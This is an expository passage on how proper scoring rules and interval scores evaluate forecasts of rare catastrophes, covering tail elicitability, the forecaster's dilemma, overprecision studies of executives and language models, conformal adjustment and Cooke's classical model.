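For some risks, the size of the worst incident matters more than the number of incidents. An organiser might want to know the largest possible loss, or the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that neither is elicitable.

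Suppose that under one belief losses can't exceed $1 billion, and under another they can't exceed $100 billion. A forecaster who gives the second belief even 0.001% weight has to report a largest possible loss of $100 billion. The correct report jumps as soon as that weight exceeds zero, which rules out any finite score, as it did for the shortest range.

Asking several questions sometimes lets an organiser calculate a quantity that is not elicitable by itself. For instance, the organiser can calculate the variance from the mean and the mean of the squares, which are both elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite number of well-behaved questions is enough to calculate the largest possible loss or the tail index.

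Nor does it help to score whole distributions. If the truth is G and a forecaster reports a mixture that gives a share w to some other distribution F, then under any proper scoring rule

excess expected score ≤ D × w/(1 − w),

where D is the expected cost of reporting G when the truth is F. As w shrinks, the excess goes to zero. The mixture can still have a much heavier tail than G, because even a tiny share of F eventually dominates among the largest losses.

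A forecaster's interval score may depend very little on whether she allows for a rare, extreme loss. Suppose again that losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $5 million. One expert knows this, and the upper bound of her central 90% range is $14.98 million. Another adds a 0.1% chance of a loss of at least $1 billion, which raises her upper bound to only $15.07 million. Their expected scores are both about 19.85 and differ by less than 0.001. If a $1 billion loss then occurs, both score about 19,700, and the expert who allowed for it does better by less than two points.

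*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result, concluding that proper scores may be uninformative when neither of two forecasters has the right tail, and that there is no benefit in using them to judge tail behaviour. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of machine-learning forecasts, also warns that forecasts with nearly equal scores can have very different tails.

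The theorem matters less if the organiser can accept forecasts of something less extreme than the tail's limiting behaviour. Brehmer and Strokorb note that analysts often estimate a tail index just so they can calculate a high quantile, such as the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded, or the average loss beyond that quantile. High quantiles are elicitable, and so is the average loss beyond one if the forecaster reports both together. But the scores may vary so much between outcomes that no realistic sample is large enough to show which of two forecasters is better.

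### The forecaster's dilemma

If forecasters are judged only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Judging them this way is tempting because catastrophes are the outcomes people care about. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

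They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a signal, which a skilled forecaster could see, and noise with twice the signal's variance. The "perfect" forecaster used the signal correctly. The "unconditional" one ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" saw the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. The table gives the continuous ranked probability scores from the simulation and the expected interval scores of 90% ranges in the same set-up. Lower scores are better.

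| Forecaster | Ranked probability score, all outcomes | Same, largest 5% only | Interval score, all outcomes | Same, largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 26.4 | 5.1 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average 2.06, but the signal behind them averages only 0.69, and the rest is unpredictable noise. The perfect forecaster's ranges are therefore centred about 1.4 too low and the extremist's about 1.1 too high. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist's advantage disappears if the signal is strong enough, because the perfect forecaster can then predict most extremes.

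A proper score becomes improper if an organiser multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. A forecaster who reports a whole distribution then does best by multiplying her honest probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, if the organiser scores only the years in which a disaster happens, her best report treats a disaster as certain, even if she gives it a 1% chance.

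*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that checks its demand forecasts only when the strawberries have sold out by midday. Even sorting all the forecasts by outcome, without discarding any, distorts the evaluation. Sorting them by forecast avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator can take all the years in which an expert gave a disaster about a 10% chance and check whether one happened in about a tenth of them.

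Organisers can emphasise large incidents and keep the score proper by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. With the continuous ranked probability score, they can count only thresholds above, for example, 100 deaths. For ranges, they can treat every outcome below 100 as 100, which, like capping high counts, keeps the score proper. Every year, including quiet ones, still enters the average. When Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64, the extremist scored 0.575, far worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.018.

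But the unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, so the weighted score hardly rewarded knowing the signal. Weighting does not add information about rare events. Lerch and colleagues also compared a correct normal forecast with one whose tails were too heavy, choosing sample sizes so that about five outcomes would fall in the tail region. For the most extreme regions, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast more often than tests based on weighted scores. Theory supports this finding because, when one of the two forecasts is true, the most powerful test uses the probabilities that both gave to all outcomes, not only those in the tail.

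### Ranges for a probability

Some experts prefer to give a range for the chance of a disaster, such as "between 1% and 10%". Nobody can observe that chance, but an organiser can score the range against whether the disaster happened. Whether such a score can be proper depends on what the range means.

Sometimes a range only reflects the format of the answer. Weather services often publish the chance of rain in bands, although the forecaster has a precise figure. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, derive all the strictly proper scores for this case. They prove that applying the Brier score to the middle of the chosen band is proper only if all the bands are equally wide, and bands for rare risks seldom are. Suppose an expert has to choose between "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%". If she is scored on the middle of the band, she does best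 by choosing the band whose middle is nearest to her belief. She should then understate the risk, reporting "below 1%" if she believes it is 2% and "1% to 10%" if she believes it is 20%.

A proper score can charge her for each boundary she crosses. To move up past a boundary at probability a, she pays a points if the disaster does not happen and gains 1 − a points if it does. If she believes the chance is q, her expected gain is

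q(1 − a) − (1 − q)a = q − a,

so she should cross exactly those boundaries that lie below her belief. The organiser may multiply the stakes at each boundary by any positive number. Mitchell and Ferro show that every strictly proper score for bands has this form, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome.

An expert may instead give a range because she has no precise figure. She might find every chance from 1% to 10% plausible and refuse to choose among them. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. The following year they published a theorem that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities.

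Suppose an honest report must have the best expected score under every probability the expert finds plausible. Compare this expert with a colleague who believes the probability is exactly 5%.

1. The colleague's honest report, "5%", must have the best expected score when the chance is 5%. The expert's honest report, "1% to 10%", must also have the best expected score there, because 5% lies in her range. The two reports therefore tie at 5%.
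2. The expected score of any report is a straight line in the probability of the disaster. The line for "1% to 10%" can't be worse than the line for "5%" anywhere between 1% and 10%, and the two lines meet inside that stretch. Straight lines can do this only if they coincide.
3. "1% to 10%" and "5%" therefore get the same score whether or not the disaster happens. The same holds for "1% to 10%" and "4%", so "4%" and "5%" also get the same score. Overlapping ranges extend the result to every report.

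Only a score that ignores the forecast meets the condition, and such a score is useless. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that a set of probabilities represents belief better than a single number. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views. Other philosophers reply that an expert with an imprecise belief should not expect a score that works like scores for precise beliefs.

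Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, offer a partial solution, which involves the person who will use the forecast. He announces how he will turn the range into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst, and pays the forecaster a share of what the decision earns him. If she knows his exact method, she can replace her range with a single probability that leads to the same decision, so her range is still not the unique best report. Singh and colleagues therefore let him draw the method at random after she has reported, from a distribution that she knows in advance. He might draw a weight v between 0 and 1 and act on the probability

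(1 − v) × lower bound + v × upper bound.

If she judges her own prospects with the same weight, misreporting either bound gives the wrong probability for all but at most one value of v. Her honest range is then the unique best report, provided that the decision is sensitive enough to small changes in the probability. A simple choice between continuing and pausing is not sensitive enough. If the user pauses only when the probability exceeds 5%, he continues under both "1% to 3%" and "2% to 4%", so the two reports earn her the same payment.

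The method also relies on the forecaster adopting a weight that somebody else has drawn. If she privately settles on 5.5%, her best report is 5.5% for both bounds. The payment still depends on whether one disaster happened, which is weak evidence of how wide her range should have been.

A forecaster can express doubt about a rate more simply by giving a range for the number of incidents. Suppose an expert thinks that a type of AI system causes either 0.005 or 0.05 disasters a year, with equal probability, while a colleague is certain that the rate is the average, 0.0275. For one system in one year, both put the chance of a disaster at 2.7%. For 100 such systems operating independently over that year, the colleague's 90% range is 0 to 6 disasters, and the expert's is 0 to 8. The expert's range is wider because she doubts the rate, and an organiser can score it against the number of disasters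 that occur.

### More informative questions

The two experts who reported "0 to 0" would give different answers to most other questions. The next table assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the 100 systems are independent and have the same incident rate, and one near miss in 100 turns into an incident.

| Question | Expert who believes 0.005 a year | Expert who believes 0.05 a year |
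|---|---|---|
| 90% range, one year | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 99% range, one year | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident, one year | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% range, 20 years | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 90% range, 100 systems, one year | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| 90% range, near misses, one year | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |

Higher quantiles only move the point at which ranges stop being informative. A 99% range is 0 to 0 for every rate up to about 0.005, so experts who expect one incident in 200 years again give the same range as those who expect one in 2,000. An incident outside a 99% range also carries a 200-point penalty, so luck affects the result even more.

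Asking for the chance of at least one incident avoids the problem, because each incident rate implies a different probability. The organiser can add questions on higher thresholds, such as 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. The sum of the Brier scores over all the thresholds then approximates a version of the ranked probability score that emphasises large incidents. For a single rare incident, asking these questions is clearly better than asking for a range.

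They do not make it any quicker to test the experts. In a quiet year, the expert who believes 0.005 has a Brier score that is better by about 0.0024. In a year with an incident, her score is worse by about 0.085. One incident outweighs about 36 quiet years, so the ranking may depend on whether it happens just before or just after the organiser adds up the scores.

### Finding enough data

The most favourable evidence about a rare risk is a record without any incidents. If the true rate is 5% a year, the chance of n years without one is e^(−0.05n). To reject that rate at the 95% level, an evaluator needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

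n ≥ log(20)/0.05 ≈ 60 years.

A single incident raises the requirement to about 95 years. Rejecting a rate of 0.5% takes 600 years without incidents. Sixty years without incidents would not show that the expert who estimates 0.5% is right, since a rate of 1% produces such a record 55% of the time. Even if she is right, there is a 26% chance of an incident in those 60 years.

Pooling similar systems means counting system-years instead of years, so 60 independent systems could provide as much evidence in one year as one system in 60 years. Pooling also makes ranges useful again. If 100 systems each have a true rate of 0.05, the range of 2 to 9 has an expected score of 9.0, against 62.9 for the range of 0 to 2. If the true rate is 0.005, the expected scores are 37.3 for the range of 2 to 9 and 2.3 for the range of 0 to 2. But copies of the same AI model share the same faults and may fail together.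 By the formula for correlated questions, if the correlation between systems is only 0.1, 100 of them provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. The systems must also be similar in relevant ways, since the absence of incidents among a thousand customer-service chatbots is little evidence about an AI system that controls a power grid.

Forecasting over a longer period requires only one system, but the rate must stay constant or the forecaster must predict how it will change. Few technologies remain similar for 60 years. A 20-year forecast would also be scored too late to help anyone choose between the experts.

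Near misses happen more often than disasters and can be counted every year. An organiser would learn within a few years which expert predicts them better. But to draw conclusions about disasters, he also needs to know what share of near misses turn into disasters, which is hard to estimate when there have been few or no disasters. If the share could be anything from 1 in 30 to 1 in 300, five near misses a year could mean a disaster every six years or every 60. The count also depends on people's willingness to report mistakes that hurt nobody, so it may rise when a company starts encouraging such reports, even if the company is becoming safer.

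## Experiments on the ranges people and language models give

Forecasts of rare harms may take decades to test, but researchers have tested people's ranges on thousands of questions whose answers they could check. The ranges are usually too narrow to contain the answer as often as people say they will, a fault psychologists call overprecision. A proper scoring rule does not directly correct this, because it rewards forecasters for reporting the range they believe in, which may itself be too narrow.

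### Finance executives and the stock market

Each quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University surveyed between 2,000 and 3,000 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies. It asked them what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. It also asked for a value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and another that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These are the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which form a central 80% range. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed 13,346 of these ranges and found that only 36.3% contained the actual return.

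The executives' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. Between 1950 and 2011, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of actual yearly returns were 42.2 points apart, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. If returns follow a normal distribution, a correctly centred range of 14.5 points would contain about 34% of returns, so the ranges' narrowness alone could explain their low coverage.

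Coverage was worst when the VIX, an index of the market swings implied by option prices, was high. At those times the executives lowered their lower bounds, but not by enough.

| Quarters | Return below the range | Return inside | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
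| If the executives were calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The survey specified which two quantiles to give, as surveys should. This made clear what the ranges meant, but it did not make the executives' beliefs accurate.

Paying these executives by interval score would not necessarily have helped either. An executive whose belief is normally distributed, and who honestly reports a range 14.5 points wide, expects to score about 20, where lower is better. If returns vary as much as they did from 1950 to 2011, she will score about 86 on average, while the correct range would average 58. But she believes a wider range would worsen her score, so she has no incentive to report one.

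The data contain far fewer independent tests than forecasts, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the one-year periods forecast in neighbouring quarters overlap. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the coverage at 7.8 percentage points, about what 38 independent questions would give. The 44-point shortfall in coverage is still more than five standard errors. Only 5% to 8% of executives usually responded, but the researchers found no evidence that overprecise executives were more likely to respond.

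Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, researchers asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. More than half came within a year of the correct answer, 20, and those with larger errors did not give narrower ranges. Ben-David and colleagues cite a survey that found the same problem in Japan, where chief executives' 80% ranges for their own stock market also contained 36.3% of outcomes.

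### Experts and novices

In laboratory experiments, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. To test whether expertise helps, they questioned information technology professionals and University of California San Diego students about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group knew one subject well and the other poorly. Experts centred their ranges closer to the true value, which made the ranges contain it more often, but they also made them narrower, which had the opposite effect. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

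The interval score reflects the experts' greater knowledge, which coverage alone does not. Suppose a novice's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and an expert's with a standard deviation of 5, and both give 90% ranges that cover only 50% of outcomes. Their expected scores are about 73 and 37, where lower is better. A novice with calibrated ranges would score about 41, which is worse than the overconfident expert. An organiser who chose forecasters only for their calibration would therefore choose the wrong one. However, someone who treated the expert's upper bound as a safe limit would be badly misled.

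### How the question changes the range

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much the people knew. If errors are normally distributed, ranges meant to contain 80% of answers would contain only about 39% when they are that narrow.

Soll and Klayman also considered whether inconsistent widths could explain the shortfall in coverage. Inconsistency lowers coverage even if the average width is right, because making a range too narrow loses more coverage than making it too wide by the same amount gains. For example, if half of someone's 80% ranges are 0.5 times the correct width and the rest are 1.5 times, their coverage is 71% under a normal distribution. Inconsistency therefore contributes to the shortfall, but Soll and Klayman concluded that the main cause was ranges that were systematically too narrow.

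People's overconfidence depended greatly on the form of the question. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes how Soll and Klayman compared asking for an 80% range in one question with asking for each bound separately. People were less overconfident when they gave the bounds separately, and Soll and Klayman suggested that having to produce two estimates leads people to consider more evidence. An online essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a range directly and 57% of the time when they gave two separate bounds.

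The two forms of the question have the same correct answer. A forecaster with a settled belief would give the same range both times, and a scoring rule could elicit it. Many people apparently have no settled range in mind and form one when asked, so the wording affects the range they give.

People do even better when they judge a given range instead of producing their own. In the two experiments of *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a given range contained the answer. Haran used a related method in a dissertation with six experiments. Participants assigned probabilities totaling 100% to a given set of intervals that covered all possible values. The ranges Haran calculated from these probabilities contained the answer significantly more often than the same participants' 90% ranges or their 5% and 95%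 quantiles. A four-step format described in *How To Survey Confidence* produced 80% ranges that contained the answer 68.1% of the time.

The difference may arise because people remember only a few similar cases. Someone who recalls four comparable values might give the lowest and highest as her range. If a fifth value is equally likely to take any place in the order, it falls within that range only 60% of the time. When she judges a range someone else chose, the share of her remembered values inside it is a rough estimate of the probability that the range contains the true value, but it doesn't have this bias.

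Organisers can therefore reduce overprecision easily by asking for separate bounds or for probabilities of given intervals. But the finance executives also gave separate bounds, and their coverage was only 36%, so forecasters still need better information even when the format is improved.

### Paying for good ranges

Few experiments have paid people according to the quality of their ranges. Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, did so with a rule that, like Winkler's interval score, uses a separate loss for each bound. Participants paid this way gave wider ranges than the control group, and their ranges contained the correct answer more often. The incentive had a stronger effect than feedback or an explicit warning. Krawczyk concluded that people give narrow ranges partly because they don't think hard enough, and that paying them by score can make them try harder.

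Scored pay also leads people who fear large losses to widen their ranges, so higher coverage does not establish that people thought harder. An experimenter could check whether the midpoints of the ranges also moved closer to the true values, since caution alone would not improve them. Paying in lottery tickets would also separate the two explanations.

Paying participants by score can also fail because they do not understand the scoring rule. In one experiment on probabilities, participants who were shown how a proper rule would pay them gave false reports about twice as often as those who were not. They tended to move their reports towards 50%, although honest reports would have earned them the most. Organisers may do better to explain briefly that honest answers earn the most, and to give the formula only to those who ask.

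Even participants who understand the rule may have too little at stake. At one dollar per point, the earlier forecaster who reports her 80% range as a 90% range loses only 33 cents on average. She may reasonably decide that finding the correct bounds isn't worth the effort. Higher stakes would encourage her to think harder, but also to be more cautious.

Clearer explanations and higher stakes will not correct a mistaken belief. An organiser can get some idea of why a forecaster's ranges miss by asking her how likely a range is to contain the answer. If she says 60% for a range she just gave as "90%", she may not have understood the request or thought about it carefully. If she says 90% and her ranges keep missing, her beliefs are wrong and she needs better evidence.

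Some economists have looked for rules that tolerate caution instead of trying to remove it. Suppose the answer must lie between 0 and 1. A participant receives

(1 − w)^γ

if her range contains the answer, where w is its width and γ is a positive number, and nothing if it misses. Let p(w) be the largest probability that a range of width w can hold under her belief. Her expected payment is p(w)(1 − w)^γ, and at the best width

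p′(w) = γ p(w)/(1 − w).

If her belief has a single peak, each further bit of width adds less probability than the last, so the curve of p lies below its tangent. At w = 1 the range contains every possible answer and p is 1. Therefore

1 ≤ p(w) + (1 − w) p′(w) = (1 + γ) p(w),

and her range holds a probability of at least 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 1/9, that is at least 90%. Caution only makes the range wider, so the minimum still holds for a cautious participant.

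This rule gives the organiser a minimum for the share of the forecaster's belief that her range holds, instead of a stated rate. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and her belief is normal with a standard deviation of 5, centred well away from the ends, her best range holds about 99.5% of her belief. He therefore can't compare her range directly with someone else's 90% range. The minimum is also a share of her own belief, so if that belief is overprecise, her ranges may contain far fewer than 90% of the answers.

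### The appeal of an informative range

People may also give narrow ranges because they want to be helpful. Yaniv and Foster argued in the 1990s that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and may prefer a narrow range that just misses the answer to a wide one that contains it. Mandelkern and his co-author use the same trade-off to explain why people appear much more overconfident when asked for ranges than when asked for probabilities. In their view, asking for a range encourages precision in a way other formats do not.

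This preference can be reasonable. If 12 incidents occur in a year, a forecast of "9 to 11" was more useful than "0 to 200", even though only the second contains the outcome. The interval score for 90% ranges, where lower is better, also favours the first, by 22 to 200. The mistake is to choose a range because it is informative and then call it a 90% range. If that is why people's ranges are narrow, organisers could ask for a median or a 50% range alongside the 90% range, so that experts could be informative without narrowing the 90% range.

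### Feedback and practice

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that much practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, citing research that includes work on weather forecasters. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day soon has hundreds of outcomes to learn from. Most people get patchy, delayed or biased feedback, and experience without good feedback can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Greenberg designed his training app to give quick feedback, partly because animals learn faster from immediate rewards.

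The finance executives had less helpful feedback. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey record to 2017 and followed individual executives from one forecast to the next. Coverage of the 80% ranges fell to 24.0% in the new surveys and was 31.5% over the whole period. None of the 280 executives surveyed in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. Yet over the whole period the forecasts were not biased towards optimism or pessimism, as the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%.

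Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but only by about 2 percentage points from an average of 12.3. They added 3 points after the first miss and nothing by the ninth. If the additions shrank steadily over those nine misses, they would total about 13.5 points and produce a range of about 26 points, compared with a historical 80% range of more than 40 points.

Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives learn rationally from each return but start with strong beliefs about how much returns vary. A simple version shows how slow this can be. Imagine an executive who believes that the standard deviation of returns is 5.5 points, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen 25 years of data. A return then differs from her forecast by 17 points. Her new estimate of the variance is

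(25 × 5.5² + 17²)/26 ≈ 40.2,

so the standard deviation rises to 6.3 points and her range widens by about 15%. A second surprise of the same size widens it by only 11%, because her belief now rests on more data.

The model also implies that the most miscalibrated people will learn the least. Boutros and colleagues grouped executives by how miscalibrated they were over their first four forecasts. After a miss, the most miscalibrated group widened their ranges by 3.2%, and the least miscalibrated group by 23.7%. Experts on rare AI harms would have even less to learn from, since they may wait years for a single surprise.

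### Language models forecasting the news

Language models, which researchers can test on many more questions, also give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles. The questions covered subjects from business and politics to crime and sport, and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' documented knowledge cut-offs. In the main test, the models could search as often as they chose before answering, using about 320,000 articles that included background news from January to August 2025.

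No model reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model, had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, chance would seldom move a coverage figure near 79% by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so the shortfall is real. The order of models with similar results is less certain. Laboratories have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe the current best.

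Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the logarithmic version of the interval score, which ranked some models differently than coverage did. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed about a third of the answers. If the logarithms are natural, each miss by a factor of two adds a penalty of about 14 points, so a few large misses may account for much of an average score of around 7.

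The researchers then varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning. The models could search for articles in the comparison of instructions, but received only background information in the comparison of reasoning effort. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Change | Coverage | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No stated rate → 90% | 68.2% → 75.3% | 11.44 → 7.32 |
| Opus 4.6 | No stated rate → 90% | 67.0% → 73.6% | 10.71 → 7.00 |
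| Opus 4.5 | Low → high effort | 65.4% → 72.6% | 7.45 → 6.74 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Low → high effort | 69.9% → 72.7% | 8.35 → 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low → high effort | 63.1% → 65.0% | 8.62 → 8.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | Low → high effort | 77.1% → 76.0% | 7.43 → 7.42 |

Stating the rate clearly helped. More reasoning helped most of the models, as it may have helped Krawczyk's participants, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. When the researchers asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models gave wider ranges at the higher rates, but not wide enough, and the shortfall grew with the stated rate.

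Coverage also fell as the true answer grew larger. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that models have trouble with scale. Part of the pattern may come from sorting the questions by outcome, which can lower even a calibrated forecaster's coverage on the largest answers. This effect is probably modest here, since the answers span many orders of magnitude.

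The evidence that models recognise hard questions has a similar weakness. Models with larger errors on a question tended to give wider ranges, but the researchers divided both the error and the width by the true answer. A small answer inflates both figures, which produces some correlation even if the model cannot tell which questions are hard. Coverage after different numbers of searches is more informative. It fell from about 86% on questions where the models searched once to 65% where they searched five times, probably because they searched more when a question was difficult. They evidently did not widen their ranges enough to allow for the added difficulty.

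Some of the questions may have tested recall rather than forecasting. One of the three published examples asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide annually by 2035, which countries had set at $300 billion at the UN climate summit in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which news reports had put at 260 by that summer. The researchers tried to filter out questions that models could answer from memory, but these examples suggest that some got through. If a fifth of the questions were like this and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, its coverage on real forecasts would be about 74%.

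Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their score to train models. Training would change the model until its ranges score well on the training questions, so a proper rule could do more than draw out an existing belief. The resulting calibration may not carry over to other questions, particularly those about rare or long-term events, because news questions that resolve within five months can hardly represent them.

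### Estimates in powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues found even lower coverage on rough estimation questions. They tested small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 1,000 questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% when asked for 95% ranges and 64% when asked for 99% ranges.

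Epstein and colleagues propose that a model works from a random slice of its full distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a 100% range taken from it covers only 65% of the full distribution. Under this theory, an organiser can recover the full distribution's range by asking many times. For a 90% range, the organiser takes the 0.05 quantile of all the lower bounds and the 0.95 quantile of all the upper bounds. Asking repeatedly can't correct errors in the full distribution itself.

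The researchers also calculated ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible power of ten, instead of using the ranges it wrote. This resembles Haran's method, in which people give probabilities for every interval. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three stated rates. The interval score improved for the two higher rates but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 for the 90% ranges, because the added width raised the score by more than the smaller penalties for misses lowered it.

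Errors in the reference answers make the models look worse than they are. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering the state would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies, not the benchmark's 10¹³. A model that sensibly gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ as its 99% range would miss the reference answer and score 201. If even 2% of the reference answers are wrong by this much, a model with accurate ranges may be unable to reach 99% coverage. But such errors would have to be very common to explain coverage of 65%.

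### Conformal adjustment

Epstein and colleagues got the best results by widening the models' ranges according to how badly they had missed on other questions. This method is called conformal adjustment. The evaluator first collects ranges for n questions with known answers and calculates for each one

sᵢ = max(lᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − uᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the bounds and yᵢ is the answer. If the range missed, sᵢ is the distance of the miss. If it contained the answer, sᵢ is zero or negative. He then sorts these values from smallest to largest and finds the one in position

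k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calling this value q, he changes each new range from l to u into one from l − q to u + q. With 500 questions and a stated rate of 90%, k is 451. If the 451st value is 2, a model's range of 10 to 12 becomes 8 to 14. If the original ranges were too wide, q is negative and the method narrows them.

The adjustment requires no assumption about how the model produces its ranges. If the value of s for the new question is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 values, the chance that it is one of the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The adjusted range contains the answer whenever s is one of the k smallest.

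The places are equally likely if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Epstein and colleagues could reasonably assume this because they split one set of questions into 500 for the adjustment and 500 for the test. The adjusted ranges contained the true answer at close to their stated rates, and the average interval score of the three main models improved.

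| Stated rate | Original score | Adjusted score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% improvement in the abstract matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at a stated rate of 99%. Even after adjustment, the 99% ranges scored as badly as a range that always contained the answer but spanned 119 powers of ten. They were therefore still too imprecise for most purposes, even though they reached the stated coverage.

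Conformal adjustment also guarantees the right coverage only on average across questions. Because it adds the same amount to every range, it can leave ranges for easy questions too wide and ranges for hard ones too narrow. And it fits the ranges to the evaluator's reference answers, so if those contain errors, some of the extra width covers the errors.

An organiser could adjust human experts' ranges in the same way, and should then score the original ranges so that experts still have a reason to report honestly. But exchangeability is hard to defend when the world changes. An adjustment based on the finance executives' forecasts from the calm years 2003 to 2006, when 59% of outcomes fell inside their ranges, would not have prepared anybody for 2008. AI systems and the ways people use them may change faster than the stock market. The method also needs at least nine past outcomes for a finite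 90% range and 99 for a finite 99% range. With one incident count a year, an organiser would wait nine years for the first adjusted 90% range, and the adjustment would depend entirely on the largest miss so far.

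## Scoring experts when the outcome is missing

An organiser who can't wait years for outcomes has to score experts against something else. He can ask them similar questions whose answers he already knows, compare their reports with those of other experts, or score them on an indicator that becomes known earlier. With each substitute, he has to assume that experts who do well on it will also do well on the question he cares about.

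### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. Hanea and Nane describe it in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* as the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their estimates. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the target questions, whose true answers nobody knows, and usually about ten seed questions from the same field, whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, she gives her median (the 50% quantile) and her 5% and 95% quantiles, which bound a central 90% range. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is calibrated, the true answer falls into them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

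The calibration score measures how well the answers to the seed questions match those probabilities. If N is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of answers in bin k and pₖ the stated probability, Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula as

T = 2N Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ),

C = P(χ²₃ > T),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom and empty bins add nothing to the sum. C is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Two experts may each have eight hits in ten, but the one whose answers fall evenly on both sides (1, 4, 4 and 1 in the bins) has a calibration score of 0.83, and the one whose answers are mostly high (0, 1, 7 and 2) has a score of only 0.03.

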